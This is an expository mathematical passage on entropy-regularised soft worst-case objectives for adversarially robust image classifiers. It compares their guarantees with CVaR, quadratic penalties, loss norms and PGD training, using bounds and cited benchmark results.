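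Another equally smooth convex function could not do much better than $V_\eta$. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (Samakhoana and Grimmer, 2025) shows that, for large $m$, any convex function of the $m$ losses that is as smooth as $V_\eta$ and never exceeds the maximum loss must fall short of it somewhere by at least about $0.81\,\eta\log m$. Smoothness here limits the total change in the weights on the perturbations when no single loss changes by more than a given amount. The entropy penalty is not exactly optimal, since Samakhoana and Grimmer construct a better function for every $m$. With two perturbations, the smallest possible worst-case shortfall is $0.5\eta$, compared with $0.69\eta$ for $V_\eta$. The growth with $\log m$ also depends on how smoothness is measured. With Euclidean distances for both losses and weights, the best error is at most $\eta/4$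 for any $m$.

### Why dimension enters

On a ball of real-valued images, the entropy penalty rules out a point mass, so the adversary has to spread its probability over a region around the worst input $x^*$. How much expected loss it gives up by doing so depends on how quickly the loss falls away from its maximum. Suppose the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the ball's norm.

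Shrink the whole ball towards $x^*$ by a factor $t$ between 0 and 1, so that each point $x'$ moves to $x^*+t(x'-x^*)$. The shrunken ball lies inside the original, fills a fraction $t^d$ of its volume in $d$ dimensions, and contains no point further than $2\rho t$ from $x^*$. An adversary that spreads its probability uniformly over the shrunken ball has an expected loss of at least $M-2\rho Lt$ and a divergence of $d\log(1/t)$. Therefore

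$$V_\eta\ge M-2\rho Lt-\eta d\log(1/t).$$

The best choice is $t=\eta d/(2\rho L)$, which is at most 1 when $\eta d\le2\rho L$. In that case

$$M-V_\eta\;\le\;\eta d\left(1+\log\frac{2\rho L}{\eta d}\right).$$

At higher temperatures the best choice is $t=1$, which gives only the trivial bound $2\rho L$. *From Infinite to Finite Programs* (2017) proves the inequality for the unit cube, and rescaling the cube extends it to the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The shrinking argument works for any norm.

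The dependence on dimension comes from the term $d\log(1/t)$. Halving the range of one pixel lowers the entropy of the adversary's distribution by $\log2\approx0.69$ nats, so halving the range of all 784 pixels in an MNIST image lowers it by 543 nats. At $\eta=0.9$ the loss would have to rise by 489 nats to offset this, far more than a classifier's cross-entropy normally reaches. The finite bound gives the same figure, because dividing the ball into cells with half its width gives $2^{784}$ cells, and the logarithm of that number is 543.

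Similar terms appear throughout the literature on entropic smoothing. *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* (Le, 2025) bounds the error by $C\eta|\log\eta|$ for temperatures up to $1/e$. The theorem assumes that a small ball of radius $r$ has reference probability at least proportional to $r^d$, so $C$ depends on the dimension $d$. *On the potential benefits of entropic regularization for smoothing Wasserstein estimators* (2022) bounds the error in the transport cost between two distributions by about $2d\eta\log(1/\eta)$ at low temperatures, where $\eta$ is the weight on the entropy term in the transport problem.

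A bound on the shortfall also limits how far soft training can end up from the min-max optimum. Let $\Delta$ be a bound that holds for every model and every training example. If training reaches a global minimum $\theta_\eta$ of the average soft worst-case loss, then the average true worst-case loss of $\theta_\eta$ is within $\Delta$ of the min-max optimum. This is because the true worst-case loss of $\theta_\eta$ is on average at most $\Delta$ above its soft loss. That average soft loss is no higher than the average soft loss of the best min-max model, which is no higher than that model's average true worst-case loss.

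### The limit of zero temperature

Consistency, the convergence of $V_\eta$ to the largest loss as $\eta\to0$, does not require a Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues prove it for penalties built from a convex function $\phi$ of the density ratio, provided that the dual problem has a finite minimiser. $\phi$ must either grow at most linearly in the density ratio, or grow faster but remain finite at every ratio. The KL divergence meets the second condition, but a penalty that is zero up to a fixed density ratio and infinite beyond it meets neither. Changing $\eta$ does not affect that penalty, so the adversary can never exceed the fixed ratio.

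The conclusion of one step in the published proof is too strong for the KL case. The step concludes that the dual multiplier $\mu$ is at least $M$ once $\eta$ is small enough, but with the KL penalty $\mu$ equals $V_\eta$, which is below $M$ for every $\eta > 0$ unless the loss is constant. The theorem still holds because the argument does show that $\mu$ cannot stay a fixed distance below $M$ as $\eta$ falls.

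The Lipschitz bound gives a rate of convergence, which consistency alone does not. In high dimensions, however, the bound guarantees a small gap between the soft and true worst cases only at very low temperatures. Two examples with invented losses show how low the temperature must be.

### Illustration: a small region of high loss

Suppose that the loss is $M$ on a region with reference probability $v$ and zero elsewhere. Then

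$$V_\eta=\eta\log\big(1+v(e^{M/\eta}-1)\big).$$

Concentrating on the region costs the adversary $\eta\log(1/v)$. If that is well below $M$, the soft worst-case loss is close to $M-\eta\log(1/v)$. If it is well above $M$, the soft loss is only about $\eta ve^{M/\eta}$. The change from one case to the other happens around $v=e^{-M/\eta}$, so a region much smaller than this has almost no effect on $V_\eta$. With $M=3$, the values are:

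| Share of the ball, $v$ | Average loss | $V_\eta$ at $\eta=0.9$ | $V_\eta$ at $\eta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1$ | $0.3$ | $1.18$ | $2.77$ |
| $0.01$ | $0.03$ | $0.22$ | $2.54$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $1.62$ |
| $10^{-20}$ | $3\times10^{-20}$ | $2\times10^{-19}$ | $1\times10^{-8}$ |

The true worst-case loss is 3 in every row. At $\eta=0.9$ the threshold is $e^{-3.33}\approx0.036$, so a region that fills 1% of the ball is too small to raise the soft worst case much. The training gradient also gives small regions little weight. For $v=10^{-6}$ and $\eta=0.9$, the Gibbs distribution gives the region a probability of about 0.00003, and nearly all of the gradient comes from inputs where the loss is zero.

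The lower bound behind the zero-temperature limit, $V_\eta\ge M-\eta\log(1/v)$, holds for any loss that is at least $M$ on a region with probability $v$ under the reference distribution. *Optimal control of ODEs with state suprema* (2018) uses a version of this bound to justify replacing an essential maximum with the logarithm of an integral.

Adversarial regions can be very small. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) measure robustness by the probability that a random perturbation violates a required property, such as keeping the right label. They describe such violations as typically very rare, so plain random sampling would need an impractical number of draws. Their method keeps the most harmful fraction of a sample, generates new samples from it and repeats, then multiplies the fractions to estimate the probability of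 a violation. If each round keeps a tenth of the sample, 20 rounds can reach a probability of $10^{-20}$.

In high dimensions, a region can fill a tiny fraction of the ball's volume without being narrow. Suppose an attack on an MNIST image succeeds only when each of the 784 pixels lies in a particular half of its permitted range. This region is half as wide as the ball in every direction, but it fills only about $10^{-236}$ of the volume. A loss of 3 there affects $V_\eta$ appreciably only if the temperature is around 0.0055 or lower.

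### Illustration: a linear loss on an $\ell_\infty$ ball

An attack does not need an isolated region to be hard to find by random noise. Let the loss be linear, $f(x+\delta)=f(x)+g\cdot\delta$, with each pixel's change $\delta_i$ uniform between $-\rho$ and $\rho$ under the reference distribution. The largest possible rise in the loss is $\rho\sum_i|g_i|$, which an attacker achieves by moving every pixel by $\rho$ in the direction of its gradient. Because the pixels are independent under $\nu$, the average of the exponential is a product of one-dimensional integrals, and

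$$V_\eta-f(x)=\eta\sum_{i=1}^d\log\frac{\sinh a_i}{a_i},\qquad a_i=\frac{\rho|g_i|}{\eta}.$$

The table is for 784 pixels with equal gradients and a largest rise of 3 nats, so each pixel can contribute up to about 0.0038 nats. The soft rise is $V_\eta-f(x)$, and the last column gives a pixel's average movement in the harmful direction under the Gibbs distribution.

| Temperature $\eta$ | Soft rise (nats) | Average movement, as a share of $\rho$ |
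|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.190 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 1.40 | 74% |
| 0.0001 | 2.66 | 97% |

At $\eta=0.9$, the soft rise is less than a thousandth of the true rise. It reaches half the maximum, 1.5 nats, only when $\eta$ is near 0.0009.

Random noise typically changes the loss by only 0.06 nats here, because the pixels' effects mostly cancel. A coordinated attack that raises the loss by 3 nats is nearly 50 standard deviations above the average change from random noise. The Gibbs distribution can tilt each pixel only according to that pixel's own contribution of 0.0038 nats, which is negligible next to a temperature of 0.9.

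The same calculation shows that a sharper proof could not remove the dimension from the Lipschitz bound. When $a$ is large, $\log(\sinh a/a)$ is close to $a-\log(2a)$, so with equal gradients the true shortfall is close to $\eta d\log(2a)$. The Lipschitz constant in this example is $\sum_i|g_i|$, which makes the bound $\eta d(1+\log(2a))$. The bound therefore exceeds the true shortfall by only about $\eta d$. At $\eta=0.001$, the shortfall is 1.60 and the bound is 2.38.

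### Three regimes for small perturbations

For real networks, the linear case becomes accurate as the radius shrinks. Wang and colleagues assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance. The loss anywhere in the ball then differs from its linear approximation at the clean input by at most $S\rho^2$. Replacing the loss with this approximation changes the expected loss under every $Q$ by at most $S\rho^2$ and leaves the penalty unchanged, so $V_\eta$ also changes by at most $S\rho^2$. With the perturbed input written as $x+\rho b$, where $b$ is uniform on the unit ball,

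$$V_\eta=f(x)+\eta\log\mathbb{E}_b\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\rho}{\eta}\nabla f\cdot b\Big)\Big]+O(\rho^2).$$

As $\rho$ and $\eta$ tend to zero, the theorem of Wang and colleagues gives the gradient-norm and variance penalties described earlier, with an explicit formula for the interpolation between them:

| Limit of $\rho/\eta$ | Term added to the ordinary loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity | $\rho\lVert\nabla f\rVert_*$ | Penalises the size of the gradient, as min-max training does for small $\rho$ |
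| A constant $C>0$ | $\frac{\rho}{C}\log\mathbb{E}_b[\exp(C\,\nabla f\cdot b)]$ | Interpolates between the other two |
| Zero | $\frac{\rho^2}{2\eta}\mathrm{Var}_b(\nabla f\cdot b)$ | Penalises the variance of the loss under small random noise |

When $\rho/\eta$ is large, the directions $b$ in which $f$ rises most dominate the average of the exponential, which gives the dual norm of the gradient. When $\rho/\eta$ is small, a second-order expansion of the exponential gives the variance of $\nabla f\cdot b$, because the first-order term vanishes when $\nabla f\cdot b$ has mean zero.

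The theorem's error term is smaller than order $\rho$ in all three regimes. This is too weak to identify the variance penalty when $\rho/\eta\to0$, because the penalty is then also smaller than order $\rho$. The argument behind the theorem supports a sharper statement. The error from expanding the exponential is smaller than order $\rho^2/\eta$, and so is the Taylor error $S\rho^2$, because $\eta\to0$, so the variance term dominates both errors.

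If $\eta$ stays near 1, the Taylor error is no longer negligible. On an $\ell_\infty$ ball, random noise adds about $\rho^2/6$ times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each pixel. This can easily exceed the variance term, $\rho^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert_2^2/(6\eta)$.

### Why the ratio $\rho/\eta$ can mislead

The theorem holds the dimension and the loss fixed while $\rho$ and $\eta$ shrink, so one pair of values does not determine which limit is the better approximation. The regimes therefore do not provide a rule for choosing the temperature, with $\rho/\eta$ near 1 as the middle ground. Wang and colleagues cite the interpolating regime when they set $\eta=2\rho$ for their image experiments, where $\rho=0.45$ and $\eta=0.9$.

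In the linear example, how close the soft rise comes to the maximum depends on $a_i=\rho|g_i|/\eta$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to pixel $i$. At $\rho=0.45$ and $\eta=0.9$, $a_i$ is about 0.004, well within the variance regime. Reaching half the maximum rise requires $a_i\approx4.3$, so $\rho/\eta$ must be about 500. In one dimension, the same temperature and maximum rise of 3 nats would give a soft rise of 1.29 nats, or 43% of the maximum.

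The rule also fails for an $\ell_2$ ball. The variance of $\nabla f\cdot b$ is then $\lVert\nabla f\rVert_2^2/(d+2)$, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. With 784 pixels, $\eta=0.9$ and a largest rise of 3 nats, the soft rise is about 0.006 nats.

The ratio also depends on the units of the input. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 changes $\rho$ from 0.45 to 114.75 and $\rho/\eta$ from 0.5 to 127.5. The gradients become 255 times smaller, so $a_i$ and $V_\eta$ stay the same.

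The soft rise also depends on how the gradient is distributed over the pixels. With a largest rise of 3 nats and $\eta=0.9$, the soft rise is 1.29 if one pixel is responsible for all of it, 0.17 if ten pixels share it equally and 0.002 if all 784 do. At this temperature, training on $V_\eta$ therefore penalises concentrated gradients much more than spread-out ones, even though an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can do the same damage with either.

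These results mean that choosing a temperature by the ratio rule does not guarantee that the objective resembles the worst case. They do not predict the robust accuracy of a trained network, which depends on curvature and on what the optimiser finds.

### What smoothing gains in optimisation

In exchange for the shortfall, the adversary has a unique best distribution, and the objective is differentiable wherever the loss is smooth in the model's parameters. For a twice-differentiable loss, differentiating the gradient formula once more gives

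$$\nabla^2_\theta V_\eta=\mathbb{E}_{Q_\eta}[\nabla^2_\theta f]+\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{Q_\eta}(\nabla_\theta f).$$

If the parameter gradient of the loss has length at most $G$ and changes at a rate of at most $H$, the gradient of $V_\eta$ changes at a rate of at most $H+G^2/\eta$. The min-max objective has no such bound because its gradient jumps at kinks.

Wang and colleagues derive a much larger smoothness constant, which contains the factor $e^{2B/\eta}$ for losses between 0 and $B$. This factor is about $10^{26}$ when $B=3$ and $\eta=0.1$. The formula for the second derivative shows that the smoothness constant does not need an exponential factor, although sampling can still take a lot of computation. *From Infinite to Finite Programs* also obtains a constant proportional to $1/\eta$ in a related convex problem.

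A temperature low enough to approximate the maximum removes much of this smoothness. At $\eta=0.0009$, the value needed for half the rise in the linear example, the second term of the bound is about $1{,}100\,G^2$, so gradient steps may have to be very small.

Smoothing can still be worthwhile for convex problems. Samakhoana and Grimmer consider minimising the maximum of $m$ smooth convex functions to accuracy $\epsilon$. Methods for general non-smooth convex problems need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, while smoothing followed by an accelerated gradient method needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log m}/\epsilon$. *From Infinite to Finite Programs* gives a version for continuous sets, where the temperature must be at most $\epsilon/(4d\log(C/\epsilon))$ for a constant $C$ and the number of steps grows with $\sqrt d$. Each step requires an accurate value for an integral over the set, which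 is hard to compute in high dimensions.

Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, and smoothing over perturbations neither changes that nor makes the inner problem easy. An algorithm that computed $V_\eta$ accurately at every temperature could approximate the maximum as closely as desired, so computing the average at low temperatures runs into the same difficulty as finding the worst input.

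The gradients of the soft and true objectives can also differ at low temperatures. In the earlier example with losses $1+\theta$ and $1-\theta$, the maximum has slope 1 for positive $\theta$, while $V_\eta$ has slope $\tanh(\theta/\eta)$. At $\theta=\eta/2$ the soft slope is 0.46 however small $\eta$ is, so a bound on the gradient error that holds for all $\theta$ cannot shrink to zero with the temperature.

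Le proves a form of convergence that allows for such switches, for Wasserstein DRO with a continuous transport cost. At a low enough temperature, every soft gradient is close to a member of the Clarke subdifferential of the true objective at some nearby parameter value. At a kink, this subdifferential contains the slopes on either side and everything between them. In the example, the soft slope of 0.46 occurs at a distance of $\eta/2$ from $\theta=0$, where the subdifferential is the interval from $-1$ to 1 and so contains 0.46. Le notes that an earlier paper stated a uniform bound on the gradient error but proved only pointwise convergence.

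The theorem implies that every critical point of the soft objective lies close to a critical point of the true objective if the temperature is low enough. The result requires a bounded set of parameters and a transport multiplier bounded away from zero, and it does not guarantee that the nearby critical point is a good one.

### From the training set to new data

Wang and colleagues also bound the difference between the soft worst-case loss on $n$ training examples and its average over the population. For losses between 0 and 1, the following holds for all models at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

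$$\text{population soft loss}\le\text{training soft loss}+\text{complexity term}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is about 0.03. The complexity term measures how many different loss functions the model class can produce over the perturbation sets. If two models' losses differ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere in a ball, their soft worst-case losses also differ by at most $\epsilon$. So if a finite collection of loss functions approximates the whole class, the corresponding soft losses approximate the soft losses of the whole class equally well.

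The same is true of the maximum, and Wang and colleagues describe their result as similar to the best bounds for min-max training. The complexity bound does not contain $\eta$, so this method of proof does not show that a high temperature makes generalisation easier, although that might be expected because the objective is then close to an average over noise.

For linear classifiers, the complexity term is of order

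$$\frac{\Lambda\sqrt d\,(\Psi+\sqrt d\,\rho)}{h\sqrt n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\Lambda$ limits the size of the weights, $\Psi$ is the largest Euclidean norm of an input, and $h$ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. For MNIST-sized images with pixels from 0 to 1, $\Psi$ can be as high as 28. With $\rho=0.45$ and 60,000 examples, the expression is then about $4.6\,\Lambda/h$. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if the weights are small compared with the margin. The bound for neural networks also multiplies together the norms of all the layers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both bounds contain extra dimension-dependent factors compared with known lower bounds.

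Even a tight version of the bound would limit only the soft loss on new data. A bound on the true worst case would also have to include the shortfall $M-V_\eta$, which is almost the entire 3 nats in the 784-pixel example at $\eta=0.9$.

Models trained with entropy-regularised Wasserstein DRO face a similar problem. According to *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024), the robust training loss of an unregularised model can bound the true expected loss directly once the sample and the transport budget are large enough, but with entropy it bounds only a smoothed proxy for that loss. The analysis also needs a positive lower bound on the transport multiplier, and its estimate of that bound shrinks exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the entropy parameter. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally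 Robust Models* (2023) bounds the difference between the regularised dual function and the ordinary loss. With a reference of scale $\sigma$ and a transport multiplier of at most $\lambda$, one term of this bound is $\tfrac12\varepsilon d\log(\lambda/\varepsilon+1/\sigma^2)$, which again grows in proportion to the dimension $d$.

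## What the soft objective guarantees, and other measures between average and worst case

A low soft worst-case loss $V_\eta$ limits how common harmful perturbations are under the reference distribution $\nu$, but it does not rule them out, because the true maximum loss can be far higher than $V_\eta$.

### A bound on the probability of a high loss

Wherever the loss is at least $t$, $\exp(f/\eta)$ is at least $\exp(t/\eta)$, and elsewhere it is positive. Its average under $\nu$ is therefore at least $\exp(t/\eta)$ times the probability of a loss of $t$ or more. That average equals $\exp(V_\eta/\eta)$, so

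$$\Pr_{\nu}(f\ge t)\;\le\;\exp\Big(-\frac{t-V_\eta}{\eta}\Big).$$

The adversary's problem leads to the same bound. Suppose the region where $f\ge t$ has probability $p$ under $\nu$. An adversary that restricts $\nu$ to this region uses $\log(1/p)$ nats and achieves an expected loss of at least $t$, so $V_\eta\ge t-\eta\log(1/p)$. Solving for $p$ gives the bound.

A classifier makes a mistake only if some wrong label gets at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct label then has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2\approx0.693$. With $V_\eta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$, the probability that a random perturbation causes a mistake is at most $\exp(-11.86)$, or about 7 in a million.

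Cross-entropy is also never negative, so the same argument works with $\exp(f/\eta)-1$ and gives a sharper bound:

$$\Pr_\nu(f\ge t)\le\frac{\exp(V_\eta/\eta)-1}{\exp(t/\eta)-1}.$$

As $\eta\to\infty$, this becomes Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability by the average loss divided by $t$. The table gives both bounds on the probability of a mistake when $V_\eta=0.1$.

| Temperature $\eta$ | Exponential bound | Sharper bound |
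|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0007% | 0.0006% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 0.17% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 10% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14% |

A soft loss of 0.1 is therefore a much stronger guarantee at a low temperature, but it is harder to achieve because $V_\eta$ rises as $\eta$ falls.

The bound applies to one input at a time. If $V_\eta$ is 0 for 99% of the inputs in a dataset and 10 for the other 1%, the average is 0.1, yet the model may misclassify every perturbation of those 1%.

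### Random perturbations and attackers who search

An attacker needs only one harmful perturbation, however rare. If 7 perturbations in a million cause a mistake, an attacker who guesses at random needs about 140,000 attempts on average, but one who follows the gradient may need a few dozen steps. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023), average-case robustness is the probability that a model classifies an input correctly under noise, and adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability is below 1. The paper uses Gaussian noise, which reaches every possible input, so the probability is below 1 for almost any classifier unless the noise is confined to a ball.

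Probabilistic robustness is the probability of a correct prediction under random perturbation. It is the right target when the perturbations come from a distribution like $\nu$, as with sensor noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PRBench* that many applications only need the risk of a mistake to stay below an acceptable level. Wang and colleagues describe their entropy-penalised method as well suited to attacks that spread the data continuously, such as added white noise.

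The bound also covers attackers with limited ability to concentrate on harmful perturbations. If an attacker's density is never more than 1,000 times that of $\nu$, the probability of a harmful perturbation can rise from 7 in a million to at most 0.7%. An attacker with a KL budget of 1 nat can raise it to about 11%. An attacker without access to the model is not necessarily limited in this way, because perturbations designed for one network often fool another.

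All of this assumes that $V_\eta$ is known, but an estimate from a sample can be far too low. Suppose the loss is 3 on a region that fills one ten-thousandth of the ball and zero elsewhere. With 1,000 random perturbations, there is a 90% chance that none lands in the region. The estimate of $V_\eta$ is then zero, and at $\eta=0.05$ the bound is about 1 in a million, a hundred times below the true probability of a mistake. The correct $V_\eta$ is 2.54, which makes the bound useless. A thousand draws without a mistake show only that the probability of a mistake is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Taking exponentials of the sampled losses cannot improve on that without further assumptions about the loss.

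### Four measures on the same losses

Entropy regularisation is one of several ways to define an objective between the average and the maximum. The table applies four of them to the five equally likely perturbations with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3. Each setting gives the worst perturbation a weight of 0.75, so the measures differ in how they weight the other four.

| Measure | Weight on 0.1 | On 0.2 | On 0.5 | On 1 | On 3 | Value |
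|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft worst-case loss, $\eta=1$ | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.102 | 0.750 | 1.68 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, $\alpha=0.267$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 2.50 |
| Quadratic penalty, $\eta=0.72$ | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.194 | 0.750 | 1.75 |
| Norm of the loss, $q=1.387$ | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.062 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 1.16 |

**Conditional value-at-risk** (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of perturbations. For a continuous loss, its worst-case density is $1/\alpha$ times the reference density where the loss exceeds the value-at-risk, and zero elsewhere. The value-at-risk is the loss that a random perturbation exceeds with probability $\alpha$. If CVaR is below $\log 2$, the model misclassifies less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the perturbations, since otherwise the worst fraction $\alpha$ would all have losses of at least $\log 2$.

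A KL budget offers a similar guarantee. The CVaR distribution's density is at most $1/\alpha$ times the reference density, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. An adversary with a budget of $r=\log(1/\alpha)$ nats can therefore choose this distribution, and may find one with a higher expected loss. The resulting worst-case loss $W_r$ is called the entropic value-at-risk. Delbaen's *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (2015) credits it to Amir Ahmadi-Javid. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) sets the budget to this logarithm to relate the measure to value-at-risk and CVaR. For the five losses with $\alpha=0.4$, the value-at-risk is 0.5, CVaR is 2.0, the entropic value-at-risk is 2.58 and the maximum is 3.

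Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train models to tolerate mistakes on a small fraction of perturbations. Their ideal objective is the value-at-risk, which is hard to optimise, so they minimise CVaR, its tightest convex upper bound. Their algorithm uses the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_c\Big\{c+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\max(f-c,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

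For each training input, the algorithm draws random perturbations, adjusts $c$ by gradient steps, and then updates the model using the perturbations whose loss exceeds $c$. The search for $c$ is convex even when the network's loss is not.

CVaR gives the same weight to all perturbations above the threshold, whether their loss is just above it or at the maximum. At a fixed $\alpha$, its density ratio is capped at $1/\alpha$, so CVaR also never approaches the maximum. Reducing $\alpha$ raises this cap but makes sampling harder, because at $\alpha=0.01$ only about one random perturbation in a hundred contributes to the gradient.

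**A quadratic penalty** replaces the KL divergence with half the average of $\zeta^2-1$, where $\zeta$ is the ratio of the adversary's density to the reference density. Wang and colleagues derive the optimal ratio:

$$\zeta(x')=\frac{\max(f(x')-\mu,0)}{\eta},\qquad\text{with }\mu\text{ chosen so that }\mathbb{E}_\nu[\zeta]=1.$$

The weight grows linearly with the loss above $\mu$ and is zero below it, whereas Gibbs weights are always positive. In the table, $\mu=0.3$, so the losses of 0.1 and 0.2 get zero weight. Wang and colleagues consider the quadratic version more stable at low $\eta$, where exponentials can cause numerical errors, but it needs a one-dimensional search for $\mu$.

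The drawback is that rare failures are very expensive for a quadratic adversary to reach. Concentrating on a region with probability $p$ has a divergence of $\tfrac12(1/p-1)$. For one perturbation in a million that is about 500,000, compared with 13.8 nats of KL divergence. The probability guarantee is correspondingly weaker. If $R$ is the value of the quadratic objective, the argument that gave the exponential bound now gives

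$$\Pr_\nu(f\ge t)\le\frac{1}{1+2(t-R)/\eta}.$$

With $R=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$, the probability of a mistake is at most 4%, compared with 7 in a million with entropy.

Wang and colleagues also consider penalties based on $|\zeta-1|$ and $\max(\zeta-1,0)$, but advise against them because the worst-case distributions are too inflexible. The published densities for these two penalties generally do not integrate to 1, because they equal the reference density where the loss is close to its maximum and are zero elsewhere. The optimal adversary also moves the remaining probability onto the maximisers. The published objective values are still correct. For the second penalty, the value is the average of $\max(f,M-\eta)$, where $M$ is the largest loss, so evaluating it requires computing the maximum, which the soft objective was meant to avoid.

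**The norm of the loss** is $\|f\|_q=(\mathbb{E}_\nu[f^q])^{1/q}$, which Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose as a sliding scale for robustness. It equals the average loss at $q=1$ and approaches the maximum as $q\to\infty$. Taking logarithms reveals its connection to the Gibbs distribution:

$$\log\|f\|_q=\frac1q\log\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\exp(q\log f)\big].$$

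This is the soft worst-case value of $\log f$ at temperature $1/q$. The worst-case density relative to $\nu$ is therefore proportional to $f^q$, which is an exponential tilt by $\log f$ instead of $f$. When training minimises the norm, the weights on the loss gradients are proportional to $f^{q-1}$, because $\nabla \log f = \nabla f / f$.

Tilting by the logarithm of the loss makes the adversary respond to ratios between losses, so, like an adversary with a fixed KL budget, it does not weaken when training shrinks all the losses in proportion. But it also exaggerates harmless differences. At $q=10$, a perturbation with a loss of 0.01 gets $10^{10}$ times the density of one with a loss of 0.001, although the model is at least 99% confident in the correct label in both cases. With the Gibbs distribution at $\eta=0.1$, the ratio is only 1.09.

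Norms with large $q$ are hard to estimate from random perturbations, so Rice and colleagues use path sampling. A Markov chain draws perturbations from densities proportional to $f^s$ relative to $\nu$, with $s$ rising from 0 to $q$, and the geometric mean of the losses at these perturbations estimates the norm. Similarly, $V_\eta$ is the expected loss under the Gibbs distribution, averaged uniformly over inverse temperatures from 0 to $1/\eta$.

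Rice and colleagues compared the two estimators on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.03 and the same number of steps for each. For an ordinarily trained model at $q=1000$, plain sampling estimated the norm at 1.2 and path sampling at 5.0, while PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts found an average loss of 18.1. For an adversarially trained model, the corresponding figures were 0.76, 0.80 and 1.41.

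These numbers also show that a bound on the probability of a high loss can offer little protection against an attacker. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a loss of at least $t$ by $(\|f\|_q/t)^q$. If the loss on a single image has a norm of 5.0 at $q=1000$, perturbations with a loss of 10 or more fill less than $10^{-300}$ of the ball, but a gradient attack still finds them.

### Training for the average, the tail or the maximum

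Robey and colleagues compared several of these objectives on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of test images that the model classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training objective | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correct under 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
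| Ordinary loss | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Tilted loss | 93.2% | 8.9% | 76.5% |
| Norm of the loss | 85.1% | 3.2% | 74.8% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| Loss at PGD perturbations | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |

CVaR training did best on random perturbations and worst against PGD. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, its accuracy under PGD was 26.0%, compared with 94.5% for PGD training.

Much of the CVaR model's lead over the PGD-trained model on random perturbations comes from its higher clean accuracy. The share of images classified correctly under 99% of perturbations was about 94% of clean accuracy for the CVaR model, 98% for the PGD-trained model and 84% for the ordinary one. By this measure, PGD training preserves correct predictions better than CVaR training does.

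PRBench reached a similar conclusion with 229 models, seven datasets and ten network architectures. Adversarial training usually improved both probabilistic and worst-case robustness, in most cases by more than methods designed for random perturbations. Those methods had higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance, but they did not provide worst-case robustness.

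Theory helps explain why tolerating a few failures makes the problem much easier. Robey and colleagues study two Gaussian classes and random perturbations in an $\ell_2$ ball. For any fixed tolerance $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/2, the best linear classifier's probabilistically robust error exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error by only about $1/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. If the classifier must withstand every perturbation, the gap does not vanish as $d$ grows.

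This is again because random directions are almost perpendicular to the one that leads straight to the decision boundary. With 3,072 pixel values, only 1% of random perturbations move an input towards the boundary by more than about 4% of the radius, and only one in a million by more than about 9%. A linear classifier that withstands all but one in a million random perturbations may therefore fail against an attacker with a tenth of the permitted radius. Probabilistic robustness requires little sacrifice in this example because random noise is a weak attack.

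Robey and colleagues define the tilted loss as the average of $V_\eta$ over the data, with tilt $1/\eta$, and credit it to Li and colleagues, whose own tilt acts on training examples. They criticise the loss because they find its gradients unstable at large tilts and see no clear relationship between the tilt and the trained model's robustness. The instability is a real difficulty when estimating $V_\eta$ from samples. The second criticism is too strong, because $V_\eta$ and $\eta$ together bound the probability of a mistake, and a budget of $\log(1/\alpha)$ nats corresponds directly to a tolerance of $\alpha$. CVaR still has the advantage of letting users set the tolerance itself.

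### Probabilistic Adversarial Training in theory

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, combine a Gibbs distribution over perturbations with weights that reduce the influence of the highest losses. The method, PAT for short, starts from two distributions over images:

$$p_{\mathrm{dis}}(x')\propto\exp(-c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2),\qquad p_{\mathrm{vic}}(x')=\frac{\exp(c_2f(x'))}{Z_{\mathrm{vic}}}.$$

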